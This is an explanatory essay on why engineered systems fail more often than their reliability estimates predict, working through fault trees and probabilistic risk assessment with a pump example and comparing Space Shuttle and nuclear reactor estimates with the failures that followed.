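# Why engineered systems fail more often than their reliability estimates say

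## What a reliability estimate says and how it is calculated

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail, and why. A company that runs thousands of identical machines for years can calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the total hours of operation. This method does not help much with a reactor protection system or a crewed spacecraft, because few copies exist and hardly any have failed. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA training presentation (Boyer, 2017), gives the example of space stations. If a thousand stations had each operated for fifty years and sixty had failed, the loss rate would be about one per 830 station-years. In fact there had been one station, with about ten years of operation and no loss.

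Engineers calculate a reliability estimate by listing the ways the system can fail, giving each a rate, and combining the rates. Regulators and managers use the result to decide whether a reactor may run or a crew may fly, often long before the system has run enough for anyone to check the estimate. Many systems have failed more often than their estimates implied, and the discrepancy can usually be traced to particular steps in the calculation.

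### The forms a claim can take

The natural measure for a system that works continuously is its failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a flight or a year of reactor operation. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirement for aircraft flight control as 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, which is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of flying.

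A standby system operates only when needed, so its reliability is stated as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when called on. Littlewood's example is the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where the requirement was 10⁻³, or one failure in 1,000 demands. Converting this figure to a failure rate requires knowing how often demands occur. With one demand a year, 10⁻³ per demand is roughly 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

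Availability is the share of time a system works. The requirement for one American air traffic control system was no more than three seconds of expected downtime a year, or about 99.99999% availability.

The mean time to failure is the measure that people most easily misread. Disk drive datasheets typically give it as 1,000,000 hours. That is about 114 years, more than twice as long as disk drives had existed when eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* discussed such figures. Schroeder and Gibson's *Disk failures in the real world* describes how manufacturers calculate the number. They run a batch of drives through accelerated stress tests, or use field data from earlier products, to estimate the percentage of drives that fail in a year. They then divide the number of hours the drives run in a year by that percentage. For drives that are always on and fail at a rate of 0.876% a year, 8,760 hours divided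 by 0.876% gives 1,000,000 hours.

The figure therefore applies to a large group of drives during their working years, when about nine out of 1,000 should fail each year. A buyer cannot use it to predict how long any one drive will last. A drive's nominal lifetime is about five years, and engineers commonly assume that wear sets in after that.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual for these calculations, describes the usual pattern of failures over time as a "bathtub curve". The failure rate starts high as defective units fail, levels off while failures occur by chance, and rises again as parts wear out. Real equipment does not always follow this pattern. In the handbook's plot of risk during a space shuttle's ascent, the curve for the solid rocket boosters is roughly bathtub-shaped, while the main engines' failure rate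 stays flat at least until the boosters separate.

Most calculations assume the flat part. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability that a unit fails within a time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is close to λt when λt is small. For the disk drive, λ is one per million hours, and over five years of continuous running P comes to about 4.3%. Even an imaginary drive that never wore out would have a 63% chance of failing before it reached its mean time to failure, because a few very long-lived units pull the mean up.

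### Random failures and design faults

Engineers call it a random failure when a part breaks down physically, such as when a bearing runs dry or a solder joint cracks. Each copy of the part fails at a different time. A design fault is a mistake in the design or software that is present in every copy and causes failure whenever certain conditions arise. No part has to break first, and replacing the unit with a new one of the same design doesn't remove the fault.

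According to Littlewood, a computer program has a probability of failure because it is uncertain when an input that makes it fail will next arrive. The program will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Suppose that a protection program gives the wrong answer for one unusual combination of temperature and pressure, and that this combination turns up in one demand out of 10,000. The program's probability of failure on demand is then 1 in 10,000.

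If the same program is used at a plant where the combination of inputs that makes it fail occurs in one demand out of 100, its probability of failure on demand becomes 1 in 100, with no change to its code. A reliability figure therefore applies to a system only under a particular operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in use. Littlewood remarks that the reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another. He adds that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they may depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing. He takes this as a further reason to treat design faults probabilistically.

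### Fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment

The main tool for calculating reliability is the fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to break a system failure down into failures of parts. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in 1962 in a safety study of launch control for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. The analysts wanted the probability of an accidental launch, which they could not establish by observation. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963) set two ground rules for contractors that still matter. Analysts were to assume that failures occur at random, and they were to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", which leaves no obvious place in the tree for a mistake in the design itself.

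Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* describes how the company's engineers soon adapted the method to aircraft, including the planned Supersonic Transport. The nuclear industry turned to such analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the standard manual, *Fault Tree Handbook*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early Apollo estimate of the astronauts' chances of reaching the Moon and returning safely was so discouraging that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Many safety standards, including some for aviation software and nuclear instruments, now require fault trees, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*.

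A fault tree covers a single system failure, while a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the probability of a whole accident by listing scenarios, giving each a probability and adding them up. Boyer works through a leak of hydrazine, a toxic and flammable rocket fuel, aboard a spacecraft. The scenarios branch on whether the instruments detect the leak, whether the valves isolate it, and whether the fuel damages the flight electronics or the scientific equipment. Each path through these branches ends in a harmless outcome, a loss of science or a loss of the spacecraft. The analyst calculates the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities along it, each conditional on what has already happened. The analyst uses fault trees to calculate probabilities for which no direct data exist, such as the chance that both isolation valves stay open.

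### The pump example

A small cooling system illustrates the whole procedure. It has two pumps, and either one alone can provide enough cooling. Both are idle until a control system sends them a common start signal.

The analyst first defines the failure by stating what counts as success. Here, success means that at least one pump starts when the control system signals for cooling, so the failure, or "top event", is that neither pump starts. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get this step wrong "a surprising number of times", often because they never checked the definition with the person who needed the answer. Two parties can also define failure differently. Schroeder and Gibson cite a disk vendor that found nothing wrong with 43% of the drives its customers had returned as faulty.

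The analyst next lists the failure modes, which are the particular ways a part or system can stop doing what it should. A pump might fail to start, stop after starting, or leak. To keep the arithmetic short, the example includes only the failure to start. The handbook gives analysts a short checklist: a part may break under conditions it was qualified for, break under worse conditions, or work properly but get the wrong command or none. The handbook calls the last of these a command fault, and an example is a pump in perfect order that stands idle because no start signal reaches it. No checklist makes the list of failure modes exhaustive, and Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst judges realistic.

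Analysts draw the tree by working backwards from the top event in small steps, identifying the immediate cause at each step. Boeing's engineers put an event under an OR gate if it would cause the next higher event by itself, and put several events under an AND gate if they must happen together to cause it. In the cooling example, a lost start signal would stop the cooling by itself, but both pumps would have to fail, since either one can do the job. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top with two branches, "no start signal" and "both pumps fail to start", and an AND gate under the second branch joins the failures of pump A and pump B.

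Each event at the bottom then needs a probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank records of the same part on actual missions as the best source, followed by life tests and suppliers' data, and then standard reliability handbooks. In the example, each pump fails to start on 1 demand in 100, and the start signal fails on 1 demand in 100,000. A figure like 1 in 100 can come from counting attempted and failed starts, or from an hourly breakdown rate. Suppose that an idle pump breaks down 28 times per million hours and that technicians test it every 30 days (720 hours). A breakdown then goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the chance that the pump is broken when it is needed is about ½ × 0.000028 × 720, or 0.01.

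To combine the numbers, the analyst looks for the smallest sets of events that suffice to cause the top event, which the handbook calls minimal cut sets. There are two here: the pair of pumps, and the signal alone. Probabilities multiply within a set and add across sets:

P(loss of cooling) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.00001 = 0.00011

That is about 1 in 9,000. Adding the probabilities slightly overcounts, because both sets could occur on the same demand, but the overlap here is one in a billion. Analysts generally accept this approximation when the probabilities are below about 0.1.

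The sum also shows which improvements would lower the estimate most. The pumps account for about 91% of the total. Halving each pump's failure probability would cut the estimate by roughly two-thirds, while eliminating start-signal failures would cut it by only 9%. Large fault trees tend to be similarly lopsided. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the probability.

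The last step is to calculate an uncertainty range. Analysts give each input a spread of possible values, often expressed as a median and an "error factor". Dividing the median by the factor gives a low value that the true value should exceed 95% of the time, and multiplying gives a high value that it should stay below 95% of the time. Software then draws values from these spreads thousands of times and recalculates the tree for each draw. The pump example can be done by hand. Suppose the pumps' 1 in 100 is a median with an error factor of 3, and both pumps' figures come from the same data, so any error is the same for both. If the signal's figure is held fixed, the estimate runs from about 1 in 47,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

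An error factor of 3 is relatively small. In the handbook's sample of shuttle data, the rate for external leakage from a burst disk (a seal that should give way under excess pressure) has an error factor of 15, so the high value is 225 times the low one. That rate is not based on any recorded failures.

These ranges can be wide, but they cover only uncertainty about the inputs. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* calls this parameter uncertainty and treats it separately from both uncertainty about whether the model has the right form and uncertainty about whether it is complete. If the tree lacks a branch, sampling from the existing branches will not widen the range to account for the missing one.

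The figure of 1 in 9,000 is inferred from other observations. If the plant needed cooling once a month, cooling would fail once every 750 years on average. People may have observed pumps starting and failing to start, and perhaps signals going missing, but inferring the figure from these observations requires several assumptions. The list of failure modes must be complete, including, for example, a closed valve in a pipe that both pumps feed. The failure rates must be right for these pumps in this building, with this maintenance. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely. The requirements must also be correct. If one pump is too weak to cool the plant on a hot day, cooling can fail while every part works as designed. Finally, the analysts must have drawn the tree and done the calculations without a mistake.

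## Comparing past estimates with the failures that followed

The estimate of 1 in 9,000 for the pump example depends on five assumptions, and the calculation doesn't show how wrong they might be. Comparing past estimates with the failures that followed gives some idea. This requires an estimate stated in advance and enough later operation to compare it with, and few systems have both. The Space Shuttle and the world's nuclear power reactors are among the best-documented cases.

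### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, because an O-ring (a rubber seal) failed in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003 because insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and punctured the front edge of a wing.

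That rate is uncertain because it comes from only two events. If the risk had been the same on every flight, any rate from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21 would be compatible with the record at the 90% confidence level. The record is enough to exclude some estimates, but not to determine which of the rest is most accurate.

The estimates from before the Challenger accident covered a far wider range. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) plots two more early estimates,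 labeled the Wiggins and Weatherwax analyses. The table below gives the number of losses each estimate implies for 135 flights and the chance of two or more, assuming constant risk and independent flights.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
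| Wiggins, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

Management's figure is about 1,500 times lower than the observed rate, a difference that luck cannot plausibly explain. The engineers' figure fits the record well. Weatherwax's figure looks pessimistic because it implies almost four losses, but if it were correct, there would still have been about a 26% chance of two or fewer. So at least two of the advance estimates were reasonable, and NASA could have used either before it lost anyone.

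### Where management's figure came from

Feynman pointed out that at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He looked for the reasoning behind that estimate and found very little.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed the history of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman acknowledged that this count included the early flights of new rockets, when engineers were still finding design errors. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure per flight would be double the risk per rocket.

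NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people. They argued that because the shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials rejected Ullian's use of history but then cited the high success rate of earlier crewed flights.

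Feynman's statistical argument is still useful for judging very small risk estimates. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, flights would succeed one after another, and no reasonable number of them could confirm the figure. If the true risk were much larger, the flights should also show near failures, and the shuttle's did. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several missions before Challenger, although the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. In his view such a bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the designers did not understand what they built.

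In at least one case, analysts had data on booster failures and set them aside. NASA wanted to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter carrying plutonium, and the launch required a quantitative risk study (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001). Jones describes what followed in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The first study found that the boosters posed the greatest danger, with a historical launch failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA replaced this with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". The Air Force objected to the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and thought the boosters' record implied a rate of about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

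If the boosters dominate the risk, the total estimate can't be much more accurate than the figure someone chose for the boosters, even if the arithmetic in such a study is flawless. Here, that choice changed the result by a factor of between 25 and 2,500.

Outside these special studies, NASA mostly did not calculate probabilities. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how engineers went through the hardware item by item and sorted each possible failure by its worst effect. If that effect was the loss of the crew or vehicle, the item went on a critical items list and needed a waiver to fly, and the engineers wrote a rationale for keeping it. This procedure produced a long list of things that could destroy a shuttle but gave managers no estimate of their combined probability.

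#### How the estimates for single components turned out

Feynman also collected estimates of the probability that the three main engines would fail. These are a fairer test of engineering judgment because they concern one well-studied component. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300. The Marshall engineers' managers claimed 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100.

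Feynman made a rough estimate of his own from the test history. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time and three in the second. Given this improvement, he guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He thought some such failures would stay contained, but he was unwilling to put the risk to the mission from surprises alone below 1 in 500.

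No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. Near the end of the program, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, put the chance of a catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652 per mission. By that standard, the estimates from Marshall's engineers and Feynman were close but somewhat high, Rocketdyne's was about 15 times too low, and management's was about 150 times too low. The consultant's estimate of 2 in 100 was too pessimistic. At that rate, the shuttle would have had only about a 7% chance of completing 135 flights without an engine disaster.

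The boosters failed less often than the history of earlier rockets suggested. NASA flew 270 of them and one failed catastrophically. At Feynman's failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets, five or six should have failed, and the chance of at most one failure was about 3%. His more hopeful figure, below 1 in 100 with special care, is consistent with the result. Part of the good record must be due to the redesign after Challenger, which estimates made before the accident could not have included.

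### Apollo's pessimistic figures

NASA once had the opposite problem. The Apollo estimate mentioned earlier put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to Jones. Another estimate held that 30 astronauts would die for every three who came back safely. NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the estimating work. The details may be unreliable, because NASA's own PRA guide for managers tells the story as a legend.

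If Jones reports the figure correctly, it was about as wrong as management's figure for the shuttle, but too pessimistic. Nine crews went to the Moon and all came home. Seven of them set out to land, and six did. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven would be about one in ten million.

One likely cause is that the analysts assumed cautious failure rates for individual parts. The effect of this caution compounds when a mission needs many parts to work. Suppose it needs 1,000 parts, and the analyst takes each to be 99.7% reliable. The chance that all of them work is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. If the parts are really 99.99% reliable, the chance is about 90%, even though no one would notice a difference of about 0.3 percentage points in a single component.

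Jones's second reason is that the danger was obvious and people acted on it. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, NASA reduced the flammable material in the capsule, let ordinary engineers challenge a design at any time, and planned missions conservatively. A pessimistic estimate can turn out wrong because people respond to it, which makes such estimates hard to evaluate. Since people don't redesign systems they believe are safe, optimistic estimates may look more accurate by comparison.

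Jones goes further and blames the Challenger accident on the decision to stop doing risk analysis. He argues that the shuttle's designers put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them, with no way to escape during launch, because they had no risk estimate. The argument is plausible but hard to test. Jones himself reports that the shuttle's political survival depended on promises of cheap and frequent flights, so a discouraging estimate might have been treated the same way as Apollo's.

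### Calculating the shuttle's early risk in hindsight

The two losses give an average loss rate over 30 years, but the shuttle changed a good deal in that time. To estimate how dangerous the early flights had been, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's final probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), made after three decades of flying, to a series of milestone flights, beginning with the first. For each flight, the model represented the shuttle's design at that date but took its failure modes and their probabilities from everything NASA had learned since.

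The result for the first flight was a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle. By mission 133, near the end of the program, it was 1 in 90. The 1 in 12 figure accounts for ejection seats, which the first four flights had for their two-person crews but most later crews did not have. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, shows that the scenarios behind the figure end with the words "ejection seats fail to save the crew". The chance of losing the vehicle, whether or not the crew survived, must therefore have been higher than 1 in 12.

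Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then dropped after each accident. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s, US environmental rules phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank. More pieces of foam then struck the shuttle during launch, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

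#### How much hindsight the model contains

Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the model's risk for the first shuttle flight as if Challenger and Columbia had never happened. They replaced the high early values for two scenarios, booster failure and debris strikes during launch, with the values from the end of the program, about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 940. The risk for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so about 70% of the retrospective risk depends on knowledge that came from the two accidents.

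The remaining 1 in 42 also includes hindsight, because an analyst in 1981 could have guessed that the flight software contained dangerous errors but could not have listed them. Orr, who worked on verifying the software, lists errors that could have killed a crew and that flew on missions before anyone noticed them. One turned up in September 1981, when astronauts training for the second flight simulated the loss of all three engines and the four main computers froze. The freeze happened only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the software detected the failure of the second. A tester found another in March 1986, after it had flown on 24 missions. In a particular kind of launch abort, it would have cut off the fuel to the control jets, and switching to the backup computer would not have helped. By Orr's account, the software still had more than 300 errors of all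 kinds at the time of the Challenger accident, and NASA and its contractors kept finding them for the next 25 years.

The retrospective figures may also be too high. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report on an earlier version of the study, which gave a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA would have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, which is more than it suffered in all 135. The chance of flying the first 24 safely would have been about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, but a model that gives full weight to every danger found in 30 years can also overstate some of them. Several later papers call the model's output the "actual" risk, but it is still an estimate, though one based on much better information.

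John Shannon, the shuttle program manager, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time." This is largely fair for the foam and the software, but less so for the boosters, given Ullian's count of solid rocket failures, the Weatherwax figure of 1 in 35, and the eroded O-rings engineers had seen on earlier flights.

#### The later risk assessments

NASA began using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) seriously after the Challenger accident. A limited study in 1995 estimated the risk at 1 in 131 per flight, and another in 1998 estimated it at 1 in 234. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding criticize such studies for giving risks many times lower than those calculated in retrospect. They attribute much of this optimism to ignoring human mistakes, which they identify as the cause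 of most launch failures.

NASA flew 69 missions from the start of 1995 and lost one. If the risk per flight was 1 in 131, as estimated, the chance of at least one loss was about 41%. From the start of 1998 it flew 47 and lost one, and at the estimated 1 in 234 the chance was about 18%. Neither result is strong evidence against the estimate. The case against both estimates depends almost entirely on the retrospective model being more accurate, and I think readers should accept that model only in part.

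The full-scale PRA that followed the Columbia accident gave an estimate closer to the actual loss rate. Hamlin and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and noted that it agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights to that date. The analysts built the model after both accidents and with both in mind, so the agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy than a successful forecast would be. Only the last six flights could test it as a forecast. All six landed safely, which had a 93% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 85.

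The model was also still changing. Its previous version had given a risk of 1 in 67, and most of the improvement since then came from real changes, such as less foam loss and the ability to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. But when the analysts reviewed their data, they also found that some earlier failure probabilities for a cracked turbine wheel were unsupported. After they replaced those values, that scenario ranked among the ten largest risks for the first time.

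### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry offers a cleaner test because its first full PRA came early and gave a definite number. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that the fuel in an American power reactor would overheat and melt, an event called a core melt, once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Boyer, the study went unused until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when people found that it gave insights into the accident that were hard to get any other way.

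Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

Three events could be bad luck, and the chance of that is easy to work out. At the study's rate, the expected number of accidents m is 15,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.75. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of three or more is

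P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

which comes to about 4%. Working the other way, three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years are compatible with true rates from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 1,900, again at the 90% level. The study's figure lies just outside that range. It was probably too low, and the error could be anything from slight to tenfold.

The comparison depends on what one counts. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. No reactor core has melted since Fukushima.

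| What is counted | Reactor-years | Expected accidents | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, up to Chernobyl | 4,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 2% |
| World, to about 2014 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 3 | 4% |
| World, to date | 20,000 | 1.0 | 3 | 8% |
| World to date, without Chernobyl | 20,000 | 1.0 | 2 | 26% |
| United States, to date | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

It seems right to leave Chernobyl out when checking the 1975 calculation, because the study analyzed American reactors cooled by ordinary water, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core and quite different behavior. Without Chernobyl (and the several hundred reactor-years of its type, which hardly affect the total), chance could easily explain the result. The case for including it is that people used the study, and still use studies like it, to judge the safety of nuclear power in general. Fukushima's reactors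 were of a type that the study covered, although they stood on a different coast with different hazards.

The count behind the first row of the table stops just after an accident, which always makes the rate look high. Benjamin and colleagues use that row to suggest that the risk was originally ten times the study's estimate, since two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years. If they had stopped counting just before Chernobyl, they would have had one accident and half the rate.

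Other authors count reactors instead of accidents, which brings the total to five core melts because three reactors melted at Fukushima. Some also include partial melting in early or experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Counting by reactor literally matches a rate per reactor-year, but the formula above no longer applies, because one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Adding the smaller incidents raises the observed rate further, but includes plants and degrees of damage that the study was not meant to predict.

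Benjamin and colleagues also sort the three accidents by whether the study's methods had covered their causes. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments misled the operators, and the study had not included this among the reasons emergency cooling might fail. At Chernobyl, the operators took dangerous actions that risk analyses of the time left out. Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima came from a known risk, though they concede that some would disagree. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so they conclude that the study was about right for the risks it included. This is reasonable, but it proves little, because they sorted the accidents after the event and put only one in the "known" group. A regulator deciding whether to license a plant also needs the total accident rate, including accidents from causes the study left out.

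Even so, a detailed calculation made before any of these accidents was off by a factor of perhaps four, while shuttle management's figure was off by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Cases not chosen for their disasters

One objection to this evidence is that people write about the shuttle because it killed two crews. A collection of famous accidents would make estimates look optimistic even if every estimate were accurate. Suppose engineers correctly give each of 100 machines a 1% chance of destroying itself. On average one will, and an author who studies only that machine will wrongly report that its estimate was badly optimistic.

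The objection is weaker against the reactor comparison, which includes every power reactor and not just those that melted down. It still has some force, because the accidents influenced when people chose to make the comparison. By 2010, there had been two accidents in about 14,000 reactor-years. The chance of two or more at the study's rate was about 16%, and few people would have called the study refuted.

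Research that begins from failures can show what tends to cause them, but not how often estimates are wrong. Williams and colleagues built their method on 54 case studies of launch vehicles, spacecraft and other large systems that had gone wrong. They tried it on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, a program that had already ended, and got a failure probability of 4.46%, against an actual 6.67%. That is a good result for a scoring system based on expert judgment. However, the scores for the separate causes differed a good deal from what had happened, so some of the agreement in the total may be luck.

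Complete records of a class of machine avoid the problem. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Anyone claiming 1 in 100,000 for a new rocket would have needed to explain why it would fail so much less often, though the record doesn't test any particular estimate. The shuttle's 1 in 68 is also well below the worldwide rate, so it is fair for Hamlin and colleagues to call the shuttle very reliable compared with other launch systems.

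Military equipment provides another broad sample, because the US Department of Defense puts its major systems through operational testing whether or not anything has gone wrong with them. The National Research Council's 2015 study *Reliability Growth* concluded that a high percentage of defense systems fail to meet their reliability requirements. A requirement can differ from an estimate, since a customer can demand more than any engineer expects to deliver. But developers normally expect a system to pass when they submit it for such a test, so frequent shortfalls suggest that optimism is common in ordinary projects, not only in those that end in disaster. Army data on helicopters, missiles, navigation systems and radar are consistent with this, with early failure rates up to six times those of the mature equipment.

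EN 1990, the European standard for structural design, sets a target for ordinary buildings that corresponds to a little over one failure per million building-years. It also states that this figure does not necessarily indicate how often structures fail, because actual failures depend heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. Engineers use the target to compare designs and to keep the safety factors in the design rules consistent.

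## Checking the list of failure modes

EN 1990 openly leaves human error out of its calculation, so engineers who use the standard know about the gap. Most gaps in a list of failure modes are accidental, and the finished calculation doesn't show where they are. Anyone judging an estimate therefore needs to know how the analysts made their list and how much such lists usually leave out.

### How analysts make the list

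Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* reviews the three traditional methods and STPA, a newer method aimed at accidents in which every part works as designed. The traditional methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and works out what each failure would do to the parts around it and then to the whole system. In an exercise on car brakes from MIT OpenCourseWare, students do this for the pedal, the brake lines, the rubber seals, the master cylinder and the pads. According to the lecture notes, the method is useful for finding single points of failure in mechanical systems. Because it considers parts one at a time, it tends to miss accidents that need two failures together. It also doesn't naturally cover mistakes that aren't part failures, such as a driver pressing the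 wrong pedal.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a plant is meant to do. A team goes through the drawings pipe by pipe and vessel by vessel, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could stop the flow, what would happen next, and what would protect the plant.

*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) describes problems that HAZOP shares with FMEA. The results depend on how well the team can imagine failures, the methods are hard to apply across all of a plant's operating modes, and the work is long and repetitive. HAZOP can also miss flaws in the design itself, because the team looks for departures from what the design intends. If the design calls for a pump that is too weak for a hot day,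 the plant can fail while running as designed.

A fault tree starts from an accident and works down to its causes, which makes it good for finding combinations of failures. However, the analyst must already have thought of the accident. Fault trees are also static, so they are poorly suited to failures that depend on order or timing. For example, one of the shuttle's software errors froze the computers only if the third engine failed within a particular half-second. Even an analyst who suspected such an error would have had trouble representing it in a fault tree.

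The methods have different gaps, so it helps to use more than one. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, propose a partly automated procedure in which software reads the connections between equipment from a plant's electronic drawings and fills in the worksheets in advance. The team then applies both HAZOP and a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by severity. The software makes it harder to skip a pipe, but people still have to think of what could go wrong in that pipe.

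### What an omission does to the estimate

Suppose that both pumps in the pump example draw water through one intake, and that debris blocks the intake on 1 demand in 2,000. The original tree leaves this out because of how the analyst defined the top event, which was that neither pump starts. When the intake is blocked, both pumps start and move no water. If the analyst redefines the top event as "no cooling water reaches the plant", the blocked intake goes directly under the OR gate at the top, and the total becomes

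P(loss of cooling) ≈ 0.00011 + 0.0005 = 0.00061

That is about 1 in 1,600, or five and a half times the original estimate. The analyst had found two of the three minimal cut sets, but those two account for only 18% of the failure probability. This percentage is the completeness of the analysis, the share of the true failure probability that comes from the failure modes it includes.

An omission lower in the tree can matter much less. Suppose the analyst had instead overlooked one way for each pump to fail to start, also with a probability of 1 in 2,000. Each pump's failure probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.0105, but the total only from 0.00011 to 0.00012, because both pumps would still have to fail. An unlisted cause adds its full probability only if it can defeat the system by itself. A reviewer with limited time should look for those causes first.

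The original uncertainty range, about 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 1,100, did not reveal the problem. With the intake included, the range is about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 700, and the original best estimate is far outside it.

### Why reviewers overlook missing branches

An obvious safeguard is to have experienced people check the tree. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. Some participants divided 100 imagined cases of a car failing to start among the branches of a full tree: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Others did the same with a "pruned" tree, from which the researchers had removed three branches.

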